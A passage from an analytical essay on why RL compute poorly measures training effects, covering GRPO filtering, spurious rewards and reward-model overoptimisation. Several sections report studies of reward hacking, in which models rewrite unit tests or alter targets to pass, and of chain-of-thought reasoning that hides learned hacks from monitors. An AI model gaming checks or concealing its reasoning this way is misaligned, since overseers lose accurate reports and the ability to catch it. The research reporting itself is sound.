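Recipes also differ in how much compute they use on groups like many of Model A's in the earlier example, where every rollout gets the same reward and GRPO has nothing to learn from. Researchers call these zero-variance groups. If each rollout passes independently with probability p, a group of G rollouts has zero variance with probability

p^G + (1 − p)^G.

With 16 rollouts per group and a pass rate of 0.01, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.99^16, or about 0.85, and the chance that all 16 pass is negligible. About 85% of groups are therefore uninformative, compared with about 1 in 33,000 at a pass rate of 0.5.

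By the earlier rule of thumb, dropping uninformative groups after scoring but before the training pass saves 6 of the 8 FLOP per active parameter for each of their tokens. The last two columns of this table give the total compute per informative group, including the compute used on uninformative groups generated along the way. They assume that all rollouts have the same length.

| Pass rate | Zero-variance groups (G = 16) | FLOP per informative group, no filter | FLOP per informative group, with filter |
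|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or 0.99 | 85% | 53.9 | 19.5 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 19% | 9.8 | 8.5 |
| 0.5 | Almost none | 8.0 | 8.0 |

At a pass rate of 0.01, a developer who doesn't filter out groups with no gradient from the reward uses 2.8 times as many FLOP as one who does, for almost the same update. Removing these groups doesn't change the direction of the combined gradient, because they add nothing to it. It can change the gradient's size, because the average covers fewer rollouts, but common optimisers rescale their steps, which cancels most of the difference.

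The filter saves much less in GPU-hours. Khatri and colleagues typically used 64 GPUs for generation and 16 for training. If the filter cut the training GPUs' work by 85% and the spare GPUs could be used elsewhere, it would save at most 17% of total GPU-hours.

The filter affects training more when there is a KL penalty, because the penalty applies to every rollout whatever its reward. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 problems that a small Qwen model had either always or never solved in 512 attempts. The reward gave no signal on these problems, so the KL penalty dominated the updates and mainly held the policy near its starting point. A developer who drops groups of rollouts on such problems from the whole loss also removes that restraint.

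Filtering doesn't reliably produce a better model. Khatri and colleagues found a higher ceiling with filtering in their short runs, but Cheng, Xie and colleagues left it out of their final recipe. In *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026), a 1.5B model averaged 71.2 across the benchmarks with plain GRPO and 70.6 with a version that filtered out uninformative groups and generated replacements.

A developer can instead replace the dropped groups, as *DAPO* does, by generating more until the batch contains only informative groups. At a pass rate of 0.01 and 16 rollouts per group, this means generating an average of 6.7 groups for every one kept. Each step then uses far more compute but also contains far more signal, and *DAPO* reports reaching the same performance sooner. Two runs with the same number of steps could thus differ several-fold in generation compute.

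Filtering happens after generation, so the developer has already spent compute on the discarded rollouts. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) tries to avoid this by estimating each problem's pass rate first and generating rollouts only for problems of intermediate difficulty. *Selective Rollout* (2026) describes GRESO, which makes a similar prediction from the rewards in earlier passes through the data. ScaleRL more simply removes a problem permanently once the model's pass rate on it reaches 0.9. Each method changes how much learning signal a developer gets from a given amount of compute.

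Measurements from real training show the same imbalance between problems. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) used groups of eight and counted the steps on which each problem contributed to the update. Easy problems contributed on an average of 5.26 steps per run, compared with 3.13 for hard problems the model went on to learn and 2.14 for hard problems it didn't. GRPO compensates slightly, because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which is smaller when successes are rare. When the hardest problems did contribute, this scaling was about 17% larger than for easy ones, far too little to offset contributing less than half as often.

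## Why does the same training change one model family more than another?

The experiments above varied the recipe while keeping the model fixed. Other researchers have trained models from several families with one recipe and one reward. The best-known of these studies used rewards that carried little or no useful information.

### Random rewards that raise scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems. Between runs, they changed only the rule for giving a response a reward of 1. Before RL, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

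| Reward | A response earns 1 if | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Its answer is correct | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Its answer matches the starting policy's most common answer in 64 attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Its answer matches a majority answer that is wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | It puts some answer in a box, right or wrong | 13.8 |

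Rewarding the model by coin flip produced almost three quarters of the gain from rewarding correct answers, even though a coin flip carries no information about mathematics. Random rewards also improved the model when the chance of a reward was 70%, 30% or 0.1%. When the chance was zero, the model didn't change.

Shao and colleagues then repeated the training on eight more models. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models improved with every reward except, in some cases, the random one. Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2 models mostly stayed flat or got worse with the spurious rewards. The OLMo 2 models improved substantially only when rewarded for correct answers. The 7B and 8B models would have used similar amounts of RL compute, apart from differences in response length.

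A low starting score may explain much of Qwen's gain. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu criticise Shao and colleagues' paper, among others, for reporting lower scores before RL than official releases or standardised evaluations do. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template, the standard wrapping around a prompt, sharply lowers the Qwen base models' scores. Much of the apparent gain from RL only brought Qwen2.5-Math-7B back to the score it already had without the template. Shao and colleagues' own results also support this explanation. When they made the model begin each response with "Let's solve this using Python", before any RL, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 36.8% to 15.2%, and a low starting score does not explain why the families respond so differently.

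### Habits, memorised answers and clipping

Shao and colleagues traced part of the difference to a habit from pretraining. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code while solving a problem and made up the program's output, since it couldn't run the code. Its answers were more accurate when it did this. Other models either wrote no code or did worse with it.

| Model before RL | Responses with code | Accuracy with code | Accuracy without code |
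|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.0% | 60.9% | 28.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.2% | 39.9% | 61.5% |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 98.0% | 21.0% | 40.0% |

(The paper gives both 28.0% and 35.0% for the top right entry. Only 28.0% fits the model's overall score of 49.4%.)

With random rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's use of code rose to as much as 95.6%. If its accuracy with and without code had stayed the same, that shift alone would have raised its score 10 points to about 59.5% (0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0), a little under half of the actual gain. In Qwen2.5-7B, training on incorrect answers reduced the use of code, which raised its score because the model had been more accurate without code. The same reward thus changed the use of code in opposite directions in two models from one developer.

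When Shao and colleagues changed the format reward to exclude responses containing Python, it no longer improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The incorrect-answer reward still improved the model's performance on MATH-500 with the same exclusion, so code can't be the whole explanation. OLMo2-7B-SFT had got worse with both original rewards, but it gained 8.9 and 5.5 points when the rewards excluded Python responses.

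Random rewards favour good and bad responses equally often, so it's puzzling that they strengthen any habit. The 2026 revision of the paper by Shao and colleagues attributes this to clipping bias in GRPO, whose clipping rule limits a token's rise in proportion to its old probability. With a limit of 20%, the incentive to raise a token's probability stops at 0.06 if it starts at 0.05, but at 0.96 if it starts at 0.8. Tokens that the model already favours have more room to rise, so training drifts towards existing habits. Without clipping, random rewards no longer raised accuracy reliably over 650 steps, although some runs improved by chance. The first version of the paper left the exact mechanism to future work.

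Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. They derived bounds on the clipping effect and concluded that it was too small to act as a useful learning signal. In their account, clipping makes a model's outputs more predictable but doesn't by itself make them more accurate. They attribute the gains to how good the model already is, because random rewards do less damage to a stronger model. If seven of eight rollouts are correct, a coin flip can reward at most one wrong answer, but if only one is correct, it can reward up to seven.

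Wu and colleagues favour a third explanation, that Qwen had seen the test problems during pretraining. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the missing text exactly for 54.6% of problems and answered 53.6% correctly from the partial question. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, which was released after Qwen2.5, neither model completed any problem exactly.

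Wu and colleagues also generated new arithmetic problems that Qwen could not have memorised. When they trained Qwen on these, correct rewards steadily improved it, random rewards made training unstable with no reliable gain, and rewards for wrong answers quickly damaged the model. In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) traced the trained Qwen model's retrieval of memorised answers mainly to layers 18 to 20. They could strengthen or weaken the effect by scaling the activity of particular neurons there. They found no such mechanism in Llama or OLMo.

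Memorised answers probably explain much of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but other results don't fit this explanation. Yan and colleagues also saw small gains on LiveMathBench, where the same questions improved with correct, incorrect and random rewards. They tentatively attributed this to better formatting and abilities the model already had. Chen, Li and colleagues found that random rewards improved Llama models as well. Some of their models were distilled (fine-tuned on another model's outputs), so they may have started with quite different policies from those of the Llama models that failed to gain in the earlier study. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped Llama on two kinds of logic puzzle but not on other tasks. Gains seem to depend on the combination of model and task.

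*Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable verifiers, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. The argument about RL compute holds whichever explanation is correct. Coding habits, memorised answers and high accuracy are all features of the starting policy, and clipping, if it matters, amplifies what that policy already favours. Counting the FLOP used for RL measures none of these.

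### Identical rollouts and rewards

In ordinary RL, each model learns from its own rollouts, so two models with the same reward still learn from different text. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, removed that difference. They used two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, which have the same architecture and size. One came from the end of pretraining, after about 3.9 trillion tokens. The other had trained on 5 billion more, from the start of mid-training, a stage that uses a smaller, higher-quality dataset with more task-specific text.

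Each checkpoint generated a set of rollouts on arithmetic word problems, and Mao and colleagues assigned the rewards by coin flip. They then trained both checkpoints on each set, using the same responses and rewards for both. The training adjusted a small set of added parameters, which started at the same values in both checkpoints. They ran each of the four combinations 16 times, with 500 updates per run.

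| Source of rollouts | Learner | Accuracy before RL | Highest accuracy after RL | Mean gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pretraining | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| End of pretraining | Mid-training | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Mid-training | End of pretraining | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later checkpoint gained more on average from each set. In its best run, its score rose from 13.5% to 80% by training on responses from a model that was right only 2.5% of the time.

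This experiment rules out any explanation that depends only on the responses or the rewards. Chen, Li and colleagues' account can't be complete, because both learners had the same number of wrong answers rewarded by chance. The experiment doesn't settle the role of clipping, which depends partly on the learner's probabilities. It does show that the same amount of training compute can have different effects, since the models were the same size and processed the same tokens for the same number of updates. The mid-training checkpoint had seen only about 0.1% more text.

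Individual runs varied widely around these averages. The later checkpoint's mean gain of 4.5 points includes one run that gained 66.5, so most of the other runs must have gained little or got worse. Mao and colleagues tested 12 mid-training checkpoints using ordinary RL with random rewards. The mean change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points at only three of them. A model's response to random rewards evidently doesn't improve smoothly as pretraining goes on.

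With correct rewards, a checkpoint from early in pretraining, at 34 billion tokens, gained 0.4 points on average, while the checkpoint from the end of pretraining gained 79.5. That final checkpoint had gained only 4.3 points from random rewards in ordinary RL, so a model may respond weakly to one reward and very strongly to another.

Two models with the same accuracy before RL can gain very different amounts from it, so researchers can't correct for the starting policy by measuring that accuracy alone. Mao and colleagues found two OLMo checkpoints that both scored 3.5% on arithmetic. After the same RL with correct rewards, the best run from one reached 8.5%, and the best run from the other reached 55%.

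The prompt also mattered. In another test, Mao and colleagues again gave random rewards, but replaced the questions with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, a checkpoint that began at 20.5% on real problems reached as much as 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, every measurement stayed between 14.5% and 23%.

### The same loophole in eight models

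Studies of RL's side effects usually concern reward hacking, which also depends heavily on the starting policy. *Countdown-Code* gives models a number puzzle as a small programming task, in which they must combine given numbers to reach a target, for example by adding and multiplying. The model writes its expression in one file, and a second file contains the test. The model can edit both, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target, or rewriting the test to accept anything. Passing the test earns the proxy reward, while the true reward depends on whether the expression solves the original puzzle, which a separate program can check exactly.

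Eight instruction-tuned models went through the same RL on 4,000 puzzles. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to cheat, and the other six got better at solving the puzzles. Family membership alone doesn't predict the result, since other Qwen models were among the six.

The experiment then added a stage of supervised fine-tuning before RL. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote about 16,000 solutions, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the test. This common way of filtering training data also keeps successful cheats, which made up about 1.2% of the remaining solutions. After fine-tuning, the models still almost never cheated. During RL, most of them began to exploit the loophole within 100 steps, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B cheated on more than 96% of puzzles in the final evaluation. Llama3.1-8B stayed close to zero throughout.

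The fine-tuning also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had learned from RL alone, always changed the target to a number it could reach. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, after fine-tuning and RL, almost always rewrote the test.

A further experiment used 2,000 fine-tuning examples and varied the share of cheats. Qwen2.5-3B's hacking rate levelled off at about 19% with 5% cheats, and at roughly 45–52% with 10% or 20%. Llama3.2-3B reached about 80% with any of the three shares, but took longer with fewer cheats. Its rate had stayed below 20% in the earlier experiment, which used 1.2% cheats, so some of its apparent resistance may have been due to too little exposure. The further experiment did not include Llama3.1-8B, and nobody has established why that model didn't learn to cheat.

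### Behaviour the starting policy never samples

The fine-tuning mattered so much because GRPO can directly reward only behaviour that appears in a rollout. Suppose a training run makes five passes over 4,000 puzzles and generates eight rollouts per puzzle on each pass, for a total of 160,000. If the starting policy cheats once in a thousand rollouts, about 160 rollouts would contain a cheat even if training never changed the rate. If it cheats once in ten million, the chance of even one cheat is about 1.6%. Doubling the RL compute in the second case would raise that chance to about 3.2%, so most such runs would still contain no cheating to reward.

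Rewarding a cheat doesn't always reinforce it. If one rollout in a group of eight cheats and passes while the other seven fail, its advantage is about +2.65. But if the other seven solve the puzzle honestly, the rewards have zero variance and the cheat's advantage is zero. Training therefore tends to reinforce cheating less in a model that is good at the task. Two families can differ both in how often they try a cheat and in how often the cheat earns more than the other rollouts in its group, and both differences compound during training.

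*Checking the Checkers* similarly concludes from work on faulty verifiers that a policy can't exploit a fault if it is too weak to produce the response that triggers it. A more capable model may therefore come under pressure that a weaker one does not, even with the same verifier and compute.

However, rewarding one response can also make a related, unsampled response more likely, because all of a model's behaviour depends on the same parameters. The model may then sample that response later. RL can sometimes change a model quite a lot this way, but researchers disagree about how often. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compared models before and after RL by giving them many attempts at each problem. The RL-trained models were more often right on a single attempt, but the base models solved more of the problems when given enough attempts. This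 suggests that RL had mostly raised the probability of solutions that the base models could already produce.

### Pressure inherited through fine-tuning

If fewer than 200 examples can change what RL does to a model, the source of its fine-tuning data matters. Developers often fine-tune on data from models that have already had a lot of RL. The student model copies responses that the teacher's reward helped to shape, even though the student's own RL compute can be zero.

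DeepSeek made DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B by fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model on chains of thought from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of R1. That step involved no RL, so a plot of side effects against RL compute would put the model at zero, next to base models that were never trained on R1's chains of thought. If its reasoning were hard to read, someone looking at the plot would conclude that RL had nothing to do with it. The model also doesn't fit clearly into one family, because its pretraining and architecture come from Qwen, while much of its reasoning style comes from DeepSeek.

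Adding the teacher's RL compute to the student's total wouldn't solve the problem, because a student trained on a thousand of the teacher's responses would get the same total as one trained on a million. A student also picks up some of the teacher's behaviours more than others, since developers choose which responses to keep. *Countdown-Code* shows that a filter based on the proxy reward can keep responses in which the teacher cheated.

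In that experiment, the inherited tendency also barely showed before the student had its own RL. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a hacking rate near zero, much like the original model, but the same RL then produced very different results in the two. The experiment shows how a behaviour can pass from a teacher to a student and grow there. It can't show that o4-mini's cheating came from RL, since OpenAI hasn't published the details of that model's training.

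### Where the RL stage begins

Measuring RL compute assumes a distinct RL stage with a natural starting point, but RL doesn't require one. *RL Excursions During Pre-Training* (2026) describes experiments that started RL much earlier than usual. The researchers pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, saved checkpoints along the way, and trained each one in three ways: with RL alone, with supervised fine-tuning alone, and with fine-tuning followed by RL.

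After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, from about 2% to about 18%. With one attempt per problem, RL alone beat fine-tuning alone on this benchmark from about 10 billion tokens onwards, and matched the combination of the two. On the harder MATH problems, RL alone improved accuracy by 5 to 10 points but remained less accurate than the other two methods.

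The earliest results depended on the random seed. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs improved considerably while otherwise identical runs didn't improve at all, and the 18% comes from the best of four seeds. At 4 billion tokens, a good run and a bad run had almost the same training reward throughout, but very different accuracy on new problems. A researcher could not have told from the compute or the training reward which of these two models had learned to solve the problems.

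The amount of pretraining doesn't determine when a model is ready for RL either. Mao and colleagues' 7B model barely responded to correct rewards after 34 billion tokens, whereas this 1B model responded after 4 billion. The tasks were similar but not identical, so the comparison is rough. A likely reason is that mathematics made up 20% of the smaller model's pretraining data, while the larger model had so far seen mostly general web text.

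The training a model received before RL also affected how RL changed it. When RL followed fine-tuning on the same questions, the model got better on its first attempt but slightly worse at finding at least one correct answer in 32 attempts. When RL started directly from the pretraining checkpoint, both measures improved. The second result is evidence against the view that RL can only make existing solutions more common, at least for a small model early in training.

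Developers have some choice over which training stage they use to teach a model a given skill. One developer could use fine-tuning to teach a model to solve word problems and then run a short RL stage, while another could use RL from the start and report far more RL compute for similar accuracy. If a third alternated between text prediction and RL throughout pretraining, there would be no single starting policy from which to measure the change from RL.

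## How does the reward change what the compute does?

Even if two models started RL from the same policy, with the same recipe and compute, training could push them towards very different behaviour, because the reward determines which responses become more likely. Optimisation pressure has a direction as well as a size, so a single number can't fully describe it.

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar et al., 2026) trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct twice with GRPO on problems from AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition. The reward came from Skywork's process reward model in one run and Qwen's in the other. Process reward models score every step of a solution, not just the final answer. Skywork's model estimates how likely the solution is to succeed, and the reward was its score at the last step. Qwen's model looks for the first wrong step, so the reward was the lowest score of any step.

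With Skywork's reward model, the policy learned to write elaborate but flawed reasoning. Its reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while its accuracy peaked at 3–4%. With Qwen's reward model, the policy learned to answer with only one sentence, "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." Because that sentence contains no mistakes, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps, but accuracy fell to zero.

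More compute would presumably have taken each policy further in its own direction. The 1.5B model was very weak at these problems, so the true reward had little room to rise. A stronger model might have gained some accuracy along with the unwanted behaviours.

Tiwari and colleagues then measured how much of the gain with Skywork's reward model came from style. They reworded the trained policy's solutions to AIME 2025 problems without changing the mathematics. The average reward dropped from 0.641 to 0.472. The policy before RL averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain (0.169 out of 0.395) came from wording alone.

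### Stronger and weaker reward models

Much of the thinking about this problem goes back to the experiments by Gao and colleagues with a "gold" reward model. Their main policy was a GPT-3 model with 1.2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on human demonstrations. They trained it with RL against proxy reward models of different sizes, using the same 90,000 comparisons to train each proxy. This equation fitted the gain in gold score:

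R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and log is the natural logarithm. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster, and a larger β makes it turn down sooner. At the peak, the slope is zero:

α − β log d − β = 0, so d* = exp(α/β − 1).

The gain at the peak is β × d*. The gold score returns to its starting level at d = exp(α/β), about 2.7 times the peak distance.

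Gao and colleagues found that a single value of α worked for every proxy size, while β fell smoothly as the proxy got larger. The table shows the effect with invented coefficients, using α = 1 for both reward models.

| KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold gain, stronger reward model (β = 0.4) | Gold gain, weaker reward model (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 7.4 | 2.72 | 1.63 | 1.36 (peak) |
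| 20.1 | 4.48 | 1.79 (peak) | 1.12 |
| 54.6 | 7.39 | 1.48 | 0.00 |

In Gao and colleagues' runs, d grew roughly in proportion to steps, so doubling the number of steps in a run that had reached d = 2.72 would take it to about 5.44. This extra compute would raise the gold gain from 1.63 to 1.75 with the stronger reward model but lower it from 1.36 to 0.83 with the weaker one.

The equation is only an empirical fit. Gao and colleagues chose it because the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so it can't be right for very small changes.

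In one example of overoptimisation, Gao and colleagues sampled answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" and kept the one that a 12-million-parameter proxy scored highest. From 10 samples, that answer was a sponge. From 100, it was a nonsensical answer about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the proxy (the sponge scored 0.23) but −0.34 on the gold model. From 30,000, it was an answer about potholes, which the gold model scored slightly above the sponge. The gold model's scores are therefore imperfect too, and Gao and colleagues note that their set-up doesn't capture the gap between those scores and what people want.

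The size of the policy mattered much less than the size of the reward model. Gao and colleagues also trained a policy with 6 billion parameters, which takes about five times as much compute per token as the smaller one. The gold scores of both policies peaked at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold. After the same number of steps, the larger policy had moved less from its starting point. They tried only two policy sizes, but in this case five times the compute didn't produce five times the optimisation pressure, or even noticeably more overoptimisation.

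### The data behind a reward model

A reward model also depends on how many comparisons its developer collected. When Gao and colleagues varied this number for a 12-million-parameter proxy, more data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance.

Extra compute didn't make up for missing data. Random guessing gives a loss of 0.693 on these comparisons. One pass over 2,000 comparisons brought the average loss down to 0.686. Four passes brought it to 0.684 but didn't improve the gold score after optimisation. One pass over 8,000 comparisons brought the loss to 0.655.

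Gao and colleagues couldn't find as clean a formula for data as for reward-model size. In September 2026, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one. The largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the largest KL divergence allowed, in nats. The formula combines two limits. A policy that has to stay close to its starting point can't concentrate much on the best responses, and a limited set of comparisons reveals only so much about which responses are best. Aouad and colleagues proved a version of this for a simplified model in which the true rewards of different responses are independent and normally distributed.

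They then tested the dependence on M with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gain, log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57.1%. This test can't really distinguish between √log M and log M, but both imply that returns diminish quickly. If the gain is proportional to √log M, going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises it by only 41%.

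The formula also implies a limit on how far RL can move a policy before the expected true reward stops rising. Leaving out constants, the limit is a divergence of about 6 nats with 600 comparisons and about 13 with 300,000. Gao and colleagues' curves suggest that going further may well lower the true reward. Two families with equal RL compute could therefore be on opposite sides of their limits because one developer collected more comparisons. However, Aouad and colleagues tested selecting and reweighting existing responses, and did not train a policy with RL.

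Collecting new comparisons during a run could matter even more. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a run into k equal stages, with a newly trained reward model for each, would add β × d × log k to the gold gain. For the weaker reward model in the table, using two stages instead of one would raise the gain at d = 4.48 from 1.12 to 2.67. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same and that distances add up across stages, and they didn't test the result.

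### What noise does to the gain

A reward model with no systematic faults can still overstate progress if its scores are noisy. Suppose that the proxy reward is the true reward X plus independent noise Z, and that both are normally distributed across responses. If we pick out responses with a high proxy score, some are there because they are good and some because the noise happened to favour them. Gao and colleagues give the expected result:

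expected true gain = proxy gain × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance and gains are relative to the average response.

If the noise has the same variance as the true reward, a proxy gain of 2 yields a true gain of 1. If the noise variance is a ninth as large, the same proxy gain yields 1.8. With the noisier reward, a developer would need a proxy gain of 3.6 to get a true gain of 1.8.

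In this formula, the true reward always rises with the proxy, so this kind of noise can't explain why the gold score eventually fell. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was that the policy began to produce responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the training data, a reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores well past the point where extra length helps. MiniMax had a similar problem with M1. The policy exploited the reward model's bias towards long reasoning, so the developers had to recalibrate the reward model during training.

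### Which parts of a response the reward depends on

A learned reward model's score can depend on anything in the text it processes, including tone, length and layout, so it can push a policy in many unintended directions. A verifier that checks only a final answer or test results does not score those features, so they can drift.

If a correct answer follows a rambling chain of thought, a GRPO update can make the rambling more likely too, even though the verifier checked only the answer.

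Many developers combine several rewards. DeepSeek used at least four to train R1:

| Reward | Part of the response it scored |
|---|---|
| Correctness, by fixed rules | Final answer |
| Keeping to one language | Chain of thought |
| Helpfulness, by a reward model | Final answer |
| Harmlessness, by a reward model | Chain of thought and final answer |

A figure for R1's RL compute adds up the processing for all four rewards, but it doesn't show how much weight DeepSeek gave each one. Changing these reward weights takes no extra compute. If a developer doubled the weight on harmlessness, the policy might change considerably while the number of GPU-hours stayed the same.

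### Effects on the chain of thought

To find out how training data affects monitorability, Xiong and colleagues trained two models, Qwen3-4B and a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, for 800 steps on each of several datasets. They rewarded only correct answers and correct format.

In most of the tests, the prompt contained a hint, and a second model, the monitor, used the chain of thought to judge whether the hint had influenced the answer. The score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 70% scores 0.56. The table gives the average gain for the two models.

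| Training data | Best gain in steps 0–300 | Further gain in steps 300–800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| All four types | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| All except instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

The number of steps was the same in every row, although compute would have varied somewhat with response length. Instruction-following data raised early monitorability almost three times as much as science data. Training Qwen3-4B on science alone made it less monitorable on coding tests. In the mathematics runs, monitorability peaked early and did not return to that peak as later steps added compute.

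Two further experiments used only mathematics problems and the smaller model. When Xiong and colleagues raised the limit on response length from 4,096 to 8,192 tokens, average monitorability fell from 0.36 to 0.29, even though the model solved slightly more problems. The score was 0.21 after training on hard problems and 0.39 after training on easy ones. Xiong and colleagues suggest that successes on hard problems were too rare to teach consistent reasoning. This is probably only part of the explanation, since the "hard" set included problems that the model solved in up to half of its attempts.

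These scores may also overstate how well the reasoning explains the answer. Higher monitorability was associated with more attention to the prompt, not with more attention from the answer to the reasoning. Since the hint is in the prompt, a model could score well by repeating what the prompt contains.

A more recent experiment isolates the effect of the reward itself. Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, trained pairs of models from the same starting policy on the same prompts. One model in each pair received a reward that matched the instructions, and the other received a reward for different behaviour:

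- **Length:** the prompt set a word limit, and the faulty reward went to responses that exceeded it.
- **Judging:** the prompt asked for a comparison of two responses that people had liked equally, and the faulty reward favoured the one from Gemini over the one from Claude.
- **Coding:** the prompt asked for a correct program, and the faulty reward went to programs that passed some of the tests but not all.

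Across these tasks and three starting models, the models with the faulty reward hacked it in 87% of rollouts on average, compared with 5% for the control models by the same criterion. A monitor that used the chain of thought flagged only 18% of the hacks. On the length task, the reasoning was mostly about staying within the limit, yet the final response could be three times too long. Neither reward scored the chain of thought, so a faulty reward on the output alone was enough to produce misleading reasoning.

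Real rewards seldom contradict the instructions this directly, so the size of the effect may not carry over to real training. Monitorability was also low throughout training, so the result is better evidence that reasoning can fail to reveal a learned hack than that RL destroys monitorability that was there before. On the coding task, the two gpt-oss models' scores varied between random seeds by about as much as their average, so even the same reward and recipe gave inconsistent results.

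Yan and Hewitt improved monitorability without correcting the reward. They had a language model infer from earlier rollouts what the reward favoured, then added that description to the training prompts. Models trained this way mentioned the rewarded behaviour much more openly, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the metric.

Other experiments have found that rewards on the chain of thought can teach a model to conceal its reasoning. Yan and Hewitt cite 2026 research that links such damage to a conflict between the reward for the reasoning and the reward for the output. R1's reward for keeping to one language should conflict with very little, because a model can describe almost any plan in one language. A researcher can check before training starts whether two rewards conflict, and the answer doesn't depend on how long the training lasts.

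### How far a good verifier helps

A defender of RL compute as a measure could reply that most of these problems come from bad rewards. If two developers use the same accurate verifier, both policies are under pressure to give correct answers, and the proxy reward stays close to the true one. This argument is reasonable, and some theory supports it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, studied verifiers that make random mistakes. They define J as the share of correct answers that the verifier accepts minus the share of wrong answers that it accepts. In their simplified version of GRPO, the probability p of a wrong answer changes at the rate

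dp/dt = −η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is positive, wrong answers gradually disappear, and the mistakes only slow this down. If J is zero, the policy doesn't systematically improve, and if J is negative, it gets worse. Rad and colleagues found the same pattern when they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards.

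Even in this favourable case, equal compute doesn't mean equal selection. Suppose half of a policy's answers are wrong. According to the equation, a perfect verifier improves the policy about 1.4 times as fast as one that accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones, and five times as fast as one that accepts 60% and 40%. Developers can also correct for known verifier errors. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes two lightweight adjustments to GRPO, both of which improved training with artificial and real verifier errors. Two runs with the same verifier could therefore learn at different speeds if only one used such a correction.

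The bigger problem is that a verifier's mistakes are often not random. Suppose that a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and only 1% of wrong ones, so J is 0.89. If that 1% consists of answers that exploit a loophole, those answers pass every time, while correct ones pass only 90% of the time, so training will favour the loophole. If every wrong answer came to exploit it, J would be 0.9 − 1, or −0.1, and further training would make wrong answers more common. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates can change as the policy does, and the equation then gives only the current direction of learning. A verifier that looks accurate on the starting policy's responses may therefore be much less accurate later.

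A perfect verifier would remove that risk, but it wouldn't determine everything the policy learns. When several kinds of response are correct, Rad and colleagues' analysis predicts that GRPO will eventually settle on whichever was most common at the start of training. With the same verifier, one model family could therefore end up writing long solutions and another short ones, all of them correct.

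## Would counting episodes, updates or bits of feedback be better?

RL compute is a poor measure partly because it depends on chips, software and model size, which have little to do with the reward. Researchers could instead count graded rollouts or model updates, or estimate how much information the scores carry. These measures still describe effort, but they are more directly related to learning.

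### Rollouts

A rollout count doesn't depend on the chip or its utilisation, and outsiders can often work it out from a published recipe. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) puts DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training at 5.3 million rollouts (10,400 steps, 32 questions per step and 16 rollouts per question).

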